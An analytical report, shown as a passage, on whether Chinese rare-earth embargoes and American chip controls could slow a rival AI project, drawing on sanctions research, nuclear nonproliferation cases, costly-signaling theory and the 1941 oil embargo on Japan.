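Carmakers run short quickly because they keep few spare parts. Chipmakers have held out much longer, even in Japan. China tightened its export controls on Japan in January 2026 after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan found other suppliers, but its total imports of the oxide still fell by about 70 percent.

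Large manufacturers have their own stocks, and the raw material passes through several companies before it reaches a chip factory. Chipmakers can also pay almost any price, so the danger is that there will be no material to buy. A kilogram of yttrium oxide sold for about $1,650 in North America in mid-November, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). That was roughly 185 times the Chinese price but far less than the price of a single AI chip.

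A shortage that reduces chip output may be getting closer. On 1 December, the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (2026) that a shortage of germanium parts was disrupting production of laser equipment for chip factories. But a factory can keep working with the lasers it has, so the effect on chip output would come later.

A complete embargo would work faster than the current licensing. Suppose it began to affect chip factories after nine months and halved deliveries of new AI chips from then on. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, a project that needed a hundredfold gain would finish two to three months late. At the doubled pace of research, the project would need only 11 months, and the embargo would delay it by about ten days. Both estimates assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate and that AI companies lose the same share of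 their chip deliveries as other buyers. They would probably lose less, because they can outbid the makers of phones and cars.

China could not easily aim an embargo at one laboratory. The coating inside an etching machine helps make chips for hundreds of customers, including Chinese ones, and China imports more than $300 billion of chips a year. Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell that to Chinese equipment makers. Its president said in August that it might have to close the Chinese sales office it had opened in April.

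Blacklisting the laboratory would be more precise but achieve little, because an American AI developer buys few dual-use goods directly from China. Beijing could also reopen its investigations of American chip companies or stop buying soybeans, as it did during the 2025 trade dispute. The lost soybean sales would hurt American farmers within a season. Such measures would punish the United States without slowing the project, so they could work only if Washington valued the lost trade more than the project.

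### Stockpiles and new mines

Neither side knows when an embargo would begin to hurt chipmakers. Ramón Barúa, who runs the rare earth company Aclara, believes much of the yttrium on sale outside China was exported before the controls, and nobody knows how much remains. Japan keeps the size of its government reserve secret. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Japan could run short of yttrium within months, which its industry minister denied. A government planning an embargo would have to guess how long its target could hold out, and the target could add to its stocks if it saw the embargo coming.

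New supply will gradually weaken China's position. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado on 9 November 2026, less than five months after China blacklisted the company. The Japanese trading company Sojitz expects more heavy rare earths from the Australian company Lynas's plant in Malaysia in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and Lynas plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. The chemical company Solvay expects to start receiving Brazilian material containing yttrium for its French operations in 2028. In Japan, Shin-Etsu Chemical plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a refinery for 16 rare earths, according to *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (Wu, 2026).

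China can discourage these projects by selling more as well as by selling less. If it lifted its export controls, yttrium prices abroad could fall towards the Chinese level of about $9 a kilogram, and a new refinery might not be able to repay its loans. Governments can remove this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. In a ten-year agreement, the Pentagon promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth material in strong magnets. Such guarantees keep mines and refineries in business even when Chinese supplies are cheap, so a Chinese embargo would probably do less damage after 2028 than before.

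## How often economic pressure has stopped weapons programmes

Washington and Beijing have mostly used export controls to win trade concessions. The evidence on whether economic pressure can make a government give up a project it considers vital comes instead from older cases, especially the American campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What the large studies count

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 2000. Some had several targets or phases, so they judged 204 outcomes. They scored each outcome from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. An outcome counts as a success if the product is 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both scales. A partly achieved goal can therefore qualify if sanctions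 made a modest contribution. By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time.

| Type of case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest change of policy, such as freeing a prisoner | 51% |
| Change of government | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 30% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 21% |
| Target is a democracy | 47% |
| Target is an autocracy | 28% |
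| Friendly relations beforehand | 46% |
| Hostile relations beforehand | 19% |

The 19 percent success rate for sanctions under hostile relations is the most relevant figure for a contest between rivals, but it overstates how well sanctions work on their own. Seven of the nine successes also involved military force or the threat of it. Nine successes at 19 percent implies about 47 cases, so economic pressure worked without force or the threat of it in only two, or about 4 percent.

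Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national output, compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore advise imposing strong sanctions at once instead of tightening them gradually. This advice conflicts with the design of an escalation ladder, which starts with mild measures.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 cases, out of 115 up to 1990, that an earlier edition of the same study counted as successes. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after the sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met all three conditions. In 18 others, he found that force had decided the outcome. In 1925, for example, the League of Nations chose a naval demonstration against Greece instead of sanctions,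 and Greece backed down because of the naval threat. In eight more cases the target made no meaningful concession, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear.

Five of the 115 cases were successes, which is about 4 percent, or 6 percent without the 30 entries that Pape thought did not belong in the data. One of the five is South Korea's cancellation of a reprocessing plant, though Pape calls the reasons for the cancellation quite unclear. Taiwan counts as a failure because it carried on after promising to stop.

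Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, debated the recount with Pape in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap between 34 and 4 percent arises because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, often alongside troops or covert action, while Pape asks whether sanctions can succeed alone. A government hoping to avoid sabotage needs the answer to Pape's question.

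Pape's figure does not measure chip controls, because he excludes what he calls a strategic embargo, in which a state denies an adversary specific goods to prevent or delay military improvements. Such an embargo makes no demand, so it is not coercion. The American controls on chips for China are largely an embargo of this kind.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a much larger dataset, known as TIES. Its 1,412 cases include 567 threats that senders never carried out, and almost half of all the cases are trade disputes. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the rate to 41 percent, and also excluding cases with no known outcome raises it to 56 percent. All three rates are defensible. Sanctions by several countries together succeeded 51 percent of the time,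 compared with 31 percent for those by one country.

### Why successful threats are easy to miss

A target that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to do so before they start, which also lets the sender keep its trade. Sanctions therefore tend to fall on targets that have already decided to resist or that thought the sender was bluffing. A study of only these cases will underestimate how effective the threat of sanctions can be.

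In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) tested this idea on 195 disputes in which the United States demanded changes to other countries' trade, labour or environmental policies. American law required officials to announce such threats, so he could count the ones that were never carried out.

| Subject of the dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
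|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% of 71 cases | 33% of 15 |
| Labour standards | 58% of 26 | 0% of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 92% of 38 | 53% of 38 |
| All | 67% of 135 | 42% of 60 |

Most targets that endured sanctions had already ignored the threat of them, so these results don't mean that a sender can improve its chances by threatening sanctions and then not imposing them.

Threats over security are much harder to count, because the target wants to hide that it gave in and the sender may want to spare an ally embarrassment. The data that Pape rechecked contain only a handful of threats that ended before any sanctions began. Drezner points out that Russia successfully used economic threats against its neighbours, whose concessions included handing over nuclear weapons.

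The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset gives weaker support to the idea that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. If negotiated settlements count as successes, senders succeeded in 46 percent of the cases that never went beyond a threat (262 of 567) and 37 percent of those in which they imposed sanctions (314 of 845). But TIES leaves out standing legal threats against countries that never broke the rules, and these may prevent the most weapons programmes.

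### Deterring programmes before they start

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looks for this hidden effect in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, under new laws from Congress, the United States began to punish countries much more regularly for seeking nuclear weapons. Miller found that the threat of sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes if they depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection. After the change in policy, only insulated, inward-looking governments started programmes, and sanctions seldom stopped them.

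In his later book, sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases (14 percent) once a programme was under way, according to *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

An invented example shows how a useful policy can have such a poor record. Suppose 50 governments consider building a bomb, and 40 drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. The success rate among sanctioned governments is 10 percent, although the policy has prevented or stopped 41 of the 50 possible programmes.

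Sanctions can still stop a programme if its leaders misjudged the risk of sanctions when they started it. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, both started before Congress passed the new sanctions laws. A government may also expect sanctions only from the United States and then find that dozens of other countries impose them too.

Nobody can observe a programme that never began, so Miller's conclusion depends on statistical comparisons. Other things also changed at about the same time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls a few years later. Miller accounts for treaty membership, but Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, suspects that the treaty may still explain part of the change. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States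 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Pakistan, Libya and Iran

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972 and later agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States cut off aid in 1977, and France withdrew from the deal the following year. But Pakistan was already working on a second way to make a bomb, using centrifuges to enrich uranium, and the United States cut off aid again in 1979 when it found out. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package. By the time the United States stopped most aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a weapon, and it tested several in May 1998.

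In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, a dissertation that studies both Pakistan and Taiwan, Miller concludes that a credible threat can halt an ongoing programme if the target depends on the country making the threat and had underestimated the risk. Pakistan depended on American aid, but in the 1980s the threat against it was not credible because its leaders could see that Washington needed them for something more urgent.

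Libya is the most complete success, but economic pressure was only one of the causes. The United States imposed broad sanctions in 1986 and the United Nations added its own in 1992, mainly over terrorism. In 1997 Pape thought an oil boycott could plausibly make Muammar Gaddafi surrender the men suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103. Gaddafi surrendered them in 1999 without one. He opened secret talks about his weapons in March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, and gave them up that December, two months after American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Hufbauer and colleagues emphasize the promise to lift sanctions, but the invasion and the interception may have mattered as much. Libya was also still far from having a bomb.

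Sanctions on Iran had mixed results. When the UN first imposed them in December 2006, Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, and by 2015 it had about 19,000. Much harsher American and European measures against its oil and banks took effect in 2012, and in July 2015 Iran agreed to put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

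The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran responded by exceeding the agreed limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran therefore accepted limits when sanctions came with a believable offer of relief, and expanded its programme when they did not. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

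Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed. Gaddafi disarmed in 2003 and lost power in 2011 after a NATO air campaign. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, a 2019 commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argues that such reversals weaken later threats.

The Iraqi case also shows how an outsider can misread the results. In 1997 Pape used Iraq as his main example of a country that would not give in, since it had endured a 48 percent loss of national output for over five years. By then Iraq had already abandoned the weapons, under pressure from inspectors and a lost war as well as sanctions, but foreign governments did not believe it had.

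### What denying supplies achieved

Sanctions can limit a programme's resources or change its leaders' motives, as Jacob (2023) found in a study of Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran. Supply controls work mainly by limiting resources, so it is fair to judge them by how much they delay a programme.

Losing the French plant closed off Pakistan's plutonium route to a bomb for a long time. Pakistan did not start its own reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998. But it had enriched enough uranium for a bomb well before then, so losing the plant delayed the programme as a whole by much less than 20 years.

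R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2014 that export controls had done less to hold back centrifuge programmes than poor management had. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1950s, and small teams in several countries have built working versions with fairly ordinary tools. Libya fits his argument. Export controls largely failed to stop it from buying designs and parts from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, yet much of the equipment was still in boxes when Gaddafi gave it up.

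The Cold War controls on computers are a closer parallel to today's chip controls. From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965. Soviet planners decided to copy them at the end of the decade, and Soviet factories began producing the copies in about 1972, roughly seven years after IBM. Western estimates in the 1980s put the Soviet lag at between a few years and more than a decade, depending on the type of machine.

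The controls probably did not cause most of the Soviet lag in computing. They were already in force in the early 1950s, when one Soviet computer was among the fastest in Europe. The Soviet Union fell further behind as computers came to require mass production, reliable parts, software and repair services. Central planners were bad at all of these. Copying IBM also meant that Soviet engineers always started late. Smugglers brought in some Western machines, though customs officers seized others, including an American VAX computer in 1983.

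The Soviet Union built more nuclear warheads than the United States despite having slower computers. Weapons designers could make up for a lack of computing power with more tests and more time. An AI laboratory has no such substitute, because training itself requires computing power.

### How far the record applies to AI

In nearly all these cases, a strong sender pressured a weak target. In the median case that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sender's economy was almost 105 times as large as the target's. The American economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's, neither country protects the other, and both can retaliate. Miller's finding about deterrence is therefore weak evidence about pressure between them. It probably holds for smaller states, though. A government that relies on American chips or troops might decide against backing a dangerous project or hosting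 one for somebody else.

China's own nuclear programme is a closer precedent. The United States embargoed trade with China from 1950, and the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear assistance in 1959 and 1960, but China still tested a weapon in October 1964. If Washington or Beijing tried to make the other abandon an AI project through economic pressure alone, the most relevant success rates would be the 4 percent for hostile targets and the 14 percent for nuclear programmes already under way. Both figures come mostly from cases with weaker targets, so the real chance of success is probably lower still. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective because of a worsening balance of power, divisions at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad.

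Timing is another problem. The threats that worked best came before a programme began, but the leading AI companies have already started using AI to speed up their research. A threat could still deter a later step, such as fully automating the research, but only if the target knew what counted as that step.

Unlike a bomb programme, an AI project also earns money. A government that gives up a bomb can tell its public that it is saving money, but one that shuts down its best AI laboratory loses exports, tax revenue and a tool that its own hospitals and factories use. However, a company with foreign customers and investors has more to lose from sanctions than a secret weapons institute. The finding that modest demands succeed more often than major ones should still hold for AI, which is a reason for asking for inspections, or for a pause in one kind of research, rather than asking a country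 to give up frontier AI.

Most of the successes were slow. In the eight cases where Pape thought sanctions had worked or might have, they took 14 months on average. Iran's concessions came more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, and Libya's came 17 years after the broad American ones. An AI project that needed only a year could be finished before such pressure worked. A threat takes less time than a sanctions campaign, which makes Drezner's finding more important, but his evidence comes from disputes over matters like fishing rules and trade barriers, where nobody's survival was at stake.

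A treaty also supported the nuclear campaign. Almost every country had promised not to build a bomb, inspectors could look for violations, and the two superpowers agreed on the aim. No treaty bans superintelligence, and the two countries best placed to enforce one are the leading competitors. Sanctions would probably still work better with many countries taking part, but the country imposing them would have to persuade each of the others that the target had done something wrong.

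The record on denying supplies may understate what chip controls can do. Many countries can build a simple centrifuge, but very few companies can make the best AI chips, and Kemp's argument is weaker for technology this hard to copy. The Soviet comparison may overstate the effect of chip controls, because Chinese laboratories compete with one another, hire well and write good software, so they are unlikely to add years of mismanagement to whatever delay the controls cause.

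## What economic pressure signals about the use of force

Whether or not a measure slows the project, the target's leaders will wonder what the sender plans to do next. They may conclude that sabotage or air strikes will follow if they continue, or that the sender chose sanctions because it wants to avoid a fight.

Pape argues that sanctions suggest weak resolve because they cost so little compared with military action. But most scholars regard them as costly signals from a determined sender, according to *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher's 2009 dissertation reviewing the debate. Each view may be right about some measures, because the costs to the sender take different forms.

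### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops, which they can't recover whether or not they carry out the threat. Or they can tie their hands by making the threat in public, which costs nothing at first but brings audience costs if they back down.

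In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff, because a signal strong enough to convince the target would leave a leader who later backed down worse off than sending no signal. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, since they lose nothing if the target gives in. But this also makes war more likely, because a leader whose threat fails can no longer back down without a serious loss.

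*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the sender can offset them by carrying out the threat. A government's bomb shelters, for example, are wasted money if there is no war but make a war less costly if there is one.

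Most economic measures involve installment costs, which the sender bears over time. A chip ban, for example, costs the sender's companies revenue every quarter, and the sender can end those losses by lifting the ban. The target may therefore expect the sender to relent, as the United States partly did when it licensed exports of the H200 chip.

| Measure | What the sender pays even if it never uses force | What it pays for backing down later |
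|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Almost nothing | Little, unless the warning leaks |
| Publishing intelligence | Possibly the loss of a source | Some embarrassment if nothing follows |
| Blacklisting one company | Sales to that company | Little |
| Banning chip sales | Large sales, for as long as the ban lasts | Little, unless leaders have tied the ban to a public demand |
| Closing rented computing power | Lost business and friction with host countries | Little |
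| Withholding power equipment | Lost sales | Little |
| Full financial blocking | Lost business and a risk of wider disruption | More, because lifting it would look like a concession |
| Public ultimatum | Almost nothing at first | A great deal |

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a disputed territory, and judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. Each read that the threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low.

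The scenario was deliberately artificial, and presidents may not reason like survey participants. If they do, a sanction that barely hurts the sender will do little to change their minds.

Governments may also tie their hands less often than the theory suggests. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book mainly about Cold War crises, argues that leaders avoid doing so because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. If even determined governments prefer to keep a way out, a target cannot safely assume that a sender that has issued no public ultimatum is bluffing.

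### How much one measure should change the target's mind

Suppose the target thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the sender is resolute, meaning that it would turn to sabotage or force if economic pressure failed. Resolute senders impose sanctions 80 percent of the time, and other senders do so 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 senders, 24 of the 30 resolute ones and 42 of the 70 others would impose sanctions. A sanctioned target therefore faces a resolute sender in 24 of 66 cases, so the sanctions raise its estimate only slightly, from 30 to 36 percent.

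Now suppose the sender does something costlier, which resolute senders do 70 percent of the time and others only 20 percent. The target's estimate doubles to 60 percent. In general, if p is the target's estimate beforehand, and r and u are how often resolute and other senders take the measure, then:

estimate afterwards = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × u)

The table applies this formula to several invented cases, each starting from 30 percent.

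| What the sender does | Resolute senders who do this | Other senders who do this | Target's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposes an ordinary sanction | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Takes a costlier step | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Relaxes an existing restriction | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Imposes a sanction, where resolute senders usually go straight to force | 40% | 60% | 22% |

Pape and his critics disagree, in effect, about whether the first or the last row is closer to the truth. If resolute governments usually skip sanctions, sanctions are a sign of reluctance to use force.

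Four or five ordinary sanctions would change the target's estimate of the risk of force about as much as the single costlier step if each were independent evidence, but they rarely are. A government that restricts chips to protect its industry will probably do so again for the same reason, so its fifth restriction reveals much less than its first.

### Sanctions and later conflict

*Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher, 2007) studied cases from 1948 to 1998 and found that military force was significantly more likely after a sanction. Democracies were especially likely to end up in a military dispute with the country they had sanctioned.

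Lektzian and Sprecher explain this with both of Fearon's mechanisms. They argue that voters and companies press democratic leaders to choose sanctions that do little harm at home, and that the target mistakes this for weakness and holds out. But the leaders have publicly committed themselves and would suffer for backing down, so they escalate, which can lead to a fight.

Venteicher finds this argument inconsistent because it treats sanctions as costly signals but assumes that targets see them as cheap. He adds that targets know every sender tries to keep its own costs down, so they would not take a low cost as proof of indecision. In his model, a sender that cares enough about the dispute moves from threats to sanctions and then to force. In his data from 1971 to 2000, a sanction in one year made a military dispute more likely in the next. The pattern is strong after 1990 but does not fit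 the 1970s and 1980s well.

Military disputes in such studies include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Serious disputes tend to produce both sanctions and conflict, so the link does not prove that one causes the other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 100 are serious, and half of these lead to sanctions and a fifth to force. The other 900 are minor, and a tenth of these lead to sanctions and a hundredth to force. Even if sanctions had no effect on the use of force, it would follow about 8 percent of the sanctioned disputes and 2 percent of the others.

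This distinction hardly matters to a target trying to predict what comes next. In the example, the target should think force nearly four times as likely once sanctions begin, though still unlikely. But the sender wants to know whether imposing sanctions will make war more likely, so cause and effect matter a great deal to it.

Peterson and Drury (2011) found in data from 1914 to 2000 that sanctioned countries were also more likely to face military action from countries that had taken no part in the sanctions. Petrescu (2007), however, found in *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success* that there were fewer military disputes in the five years after a dispute that led to sanctions, and more after one that did not. She studied sanctions on countries involved in a military dispute, so her results are weaker evidence about sanctions that come before any clash.

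A sender may also hope that sanctions on one country will warn others. Venteicher tested this by looking for changes in American relations with countries that were in the same region as a sanctioned state or had similar human rights records. He found no direct evidence of this effect, but his measures may have been too crude to detect it.

### Sanctions in place of a preventive war

A state that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it is still stronger. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, use a formal model and two historical cases to argue that sanctions can prevent such wars by slowing the rival's rise. For example, a state might be willing to sabotage a rival AI project that would overtake its own within a year. If chip controls extend that to two years, the state can wait.

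One of McCormack and Pascoe's cases is Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when it could no longer get Western weapons and parts. By the end of the war, only 12 of its 500 helicopters worked, according to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*. McCormack and Pascoe also claim that Western sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 prevented it from taking Kyiv, as quoted in *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict*, a set of course notes. Nobody can observe what Russia would have done without sanctions, and it did try to take Kyiv in 2022, so at best the sanctions delayed the attempt.

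In the model, sanctions prevent war only if they are moderately severe. Weak sanctions don't slow the target's rise. Very destructive ones give the sender such an advantage that it can't credibly promise to lift them, and the target may attack while it still can.

If this theory is right, Beijing has less reason to fear an American attack while chip controls are working than when they begin to fail. A sudden rise in Huawei's output, or a breakthrough that needed few chips, could make Washington more willing to consider sabotage. New restrictions at that point would be a more worrying sign than the same restrictions imposed a few years earlier.

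### The 1941 embargo on Japan

The best-known case of economic pressure ending in an attack began in July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission to pay for anything it bought there. Britain and the Dutch authorities took similar steps. Roosevelt seems to have meant to let some oil through, but officials would not release the money for it, and within weeks the freeze had become a complete oil embargo.

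Japan imported most of its oil, mainly from the United States. At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that reserves would last about two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. Every month of negotiation therefore used up fuel that Japan would need if the talks failed. Japan's leaders also knew that American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. On 6 September they agreed to finish preparing for war by late October while diplomacy continued, and on 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

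Japan's leaders had planned to expand before the embargo. At the start of July, they approved the advance into southern Indochina, knowing that it could lead to war with Britain and the United States. But the embargo gave them a deadline, and Roosevelt's growing list of demands left them little hope that it would end. The embargo's effect on fuel probably mattered more than anything it signalled, because Japan would have been running out of oil even if its leaders had been certain that the United States would never attack.

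Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) call this a war of economic dependence, in which a state fights because it fears relying on others for something vital. They think such wars may be infrequent. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, explain why the weaker side might start one. In their model, a powerful state can restrict a weaker one's growth and cannot credibly promise to stop. War becomes possible when the future output lost to this restriction exceeds what the two sides would lose by fighting. For example, if the pressure would destroy 80 units of output and the two sides would lose a total of 50 by fighting, no peaceful bargain satisfies both. If they would lose 500 by fighting, they can find one.

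A Chinese AI project that lost its chip supply would be in a different position from the Japanese navy.

| | Japan in 1941 | China after a chip cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stocks | Shrink every month as ships and aircraft burn oil | Keep working, but fall behind newer chips |
| Production at home | Very little oil | A growing chip industry |
| Getting more by force | Oilfields within reach of the army and navy | Factories in Taiwan that need foreign machines, parts and engineers |
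| Cost of a war | Enormous, but leaders hoped to keep it short | Possibly nuclear |

A laboratory can run the same chips for years, so cutting off its supply of new ones does not force its government to choose between fighting and losing the computing power it already has. The pressure to act early would come instead from a rival's progress. If China's leaders believed that an American project would bring lasting dominance within a year, they would have a deadline for acting even though their own chips still worked.

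A war over Taiwan would probably not give China working chip factories. But the more completely the United States cuts China off from Taiwanese chips, the less China would lose if a war destroyed those factories, while American companies would lose most of their supply. Chip controls could therefore weaken one of China's reasons to avoid war.

Nuclear war would be so destructive that the condition in Monteiro and Debs's model is hard to meet. A covert cyberattack on a rival's data centres would expose the attacker to much less harm, so it is a more likely response to economic pressure than an attack like Pearl Harbor.

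### Why another chip restriction would reveal little

Chinese leaders have no strong reason to see one more American chip restriction as a step towards force. The 2022 controls came before any demand about a particular AI project, and Washington has since loosened and tightened them. It has also shown a commercial motive by taking a share of H200 revenue. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington put off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.

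A target that has watched all this might put the chance of another restriction at 90 percent if Washington is resolute and 85 percent if Washington cares only about trade and military advantage. A new restriction would then raise the target's estimate that Washington is resolute from 30 percent to only 31 percent. Likewise, Beijing has used rare earths and gallium as bargaining chips in trade talks, so Washington would learn little from another Chinese mineral ban about whether China was ready to sabotage an American laboratory.

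Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, experts there expect a gradual competition rather than a sudden strategic defeat. This would make them less inclined to look for signs of an attack. He accepts that a single dramatic breakthrough could change their minds. Officials who had treated chip controls as trade policy might then start to see them as preparation for something worse.

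### Signals that would stand out

A stated demand would be the clearest break with past American policy. If Washington told Beijing to admit inspectors to a particular data centre and restricted chips only after a refusal, Beijing could not easily attribute the restriction to trade rivalry. A private demand would make the purpose clear without humiliating the target, but it would not commit the sender to following through.

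When the sender sets a deadline, everyone who knows about it can see whether the sender keeps its word. In November 1990, for example, the UN Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait, and American-led forces began bombing soon after the deadline passed. But the target also learns how long it has, which is dangerous if the project could finish before the deadline.

Economic pressure that costs the sender's own companies money helps show that the sender is serious, especially if it turns down a profitable compromise. A pause in automated research at the sender's own laboratories would be even more striking. A government that only wanted to stay ahead would be very unlikely to pause, so the target would learn that the sender feared the technology itself. The pause would be weaker evidence that the sender was ready to use force, since a government that fears AI may also fear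 war.

A bluffing government would struggle to get allies to join in economic pressure. The Dutch and Japanese governments would want evidence before giving up more equipment sales, so their agreement would suggest that they had seen some. But allies who support sanctions may oppose sabotage, so a broad coalition could make the economic pressure look more durable and an attack look less likely.

Visible preparation for force is the most direct evidence that a state may use it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that he was evacuating military families from the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received this report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. The evacuation and the hospital orders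 had reducible costs, because they were a nuisance in peacetime but would have saved lives in a war.

A sender worried about an AI project could do something similar by preparing for retaliation. It could stockpile yttrium and gallium, move spare transformers to safe places, and tell its power companies and laboratories to expect cyberattacks. Each step would reduce the harm that retaliation could do to the sender, which would make a threat of sabotage more believable. The target might still dismiss some of these steps as ordinary caution, particularly the stockpiles, which American and Japanese companies want anyway.

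Military preparation can also mislead or provoke. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that a state can bluff with a military build-up, because mobilizing costs money and improves the state's chances in a war. The United States had kept its Pacific fleet in Hawaii since 1940 partly to deter Japan, and Japan attacked it there in 1941.

### Whether the target slows down, hides or hurries

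Even a target that believes the sender's threat may not stop. MIRI suggests that cautious leaders might give up a project if they were nearly certain to lose a huge investment. But fear or ambition could lead them to accept risks they would normally avoid. A government might also hesitate to restrain its AI companies because doing so could ruin its only chance of winning.

Mazarr expects threats to encourage secrecy and an arms race. A laboratory might hide its work by spreading its chips across more buildings, using front companies or ceasing to publish research. If hiding wasted a fifth of the laboratory's computing power, it would delay the project by about a month at the growth rates used earlier. But the sender would know less about the project, and might strike because it could no longer rule out the worst case.

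Hurrying is the more dangerous response. Suppose a project needs 12 months, and its leaders see a 5 percent chance each month that the sender will destroy it. By their estimate, they have a 54 percent chance of finishing. If they could finish in eight months by taking chips from customers and cutting safety tests, their chance would rise to 66 percent. Now suppose sanctions convince them that the monthly risk is 10 percent. Their estimated chance of finishing falls to 28 percent at the normal pace and 43 percent if they hurry. Success now looks less likely, but the gain from hurrying has grown from 12 percentage points to 15.

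Whether these leaders carry on depends on what they would gain or lose. Suppose success is worth 100 units to them, and they would lose 100 if the sender destroyed the project. At a 43 percent chance of success, carrying on has an expected value of about minus 14. They should stop if they would lose nothing by stopping. But if they expect a rival to gain lasting dominance after they stop, and value that at minus 60, they should hurry. A sender that keeps racing to build AI therefore makes its threat less effective.

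Economic pressure could lead the target to rush, testing its models less and supervising its automated research less closely. That would be worst for a sender that mainly fears loss of control, because it would increase the danger the sender wanted to reduce. For a sender worried only about dominance, a rushed project that fails might be a good result.

So far, Chinese companies have mostly responded to American controls by looking for computing power elsewhere. This does not show how they would respond to a demand to stop. They have been trying to catch up throughout, so it's hard to tell how much faster the controls made them work.

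The stage of the project probably matters as well, since the same sanction could slow an early project and speed up a late one. A laboratory two years from its goal cannot expect to finish before the sender reacts, so its government has reason to negotiate. A laboratory two months away may decide that finishing quickly is its best protection.

### How the order of measures changes the message

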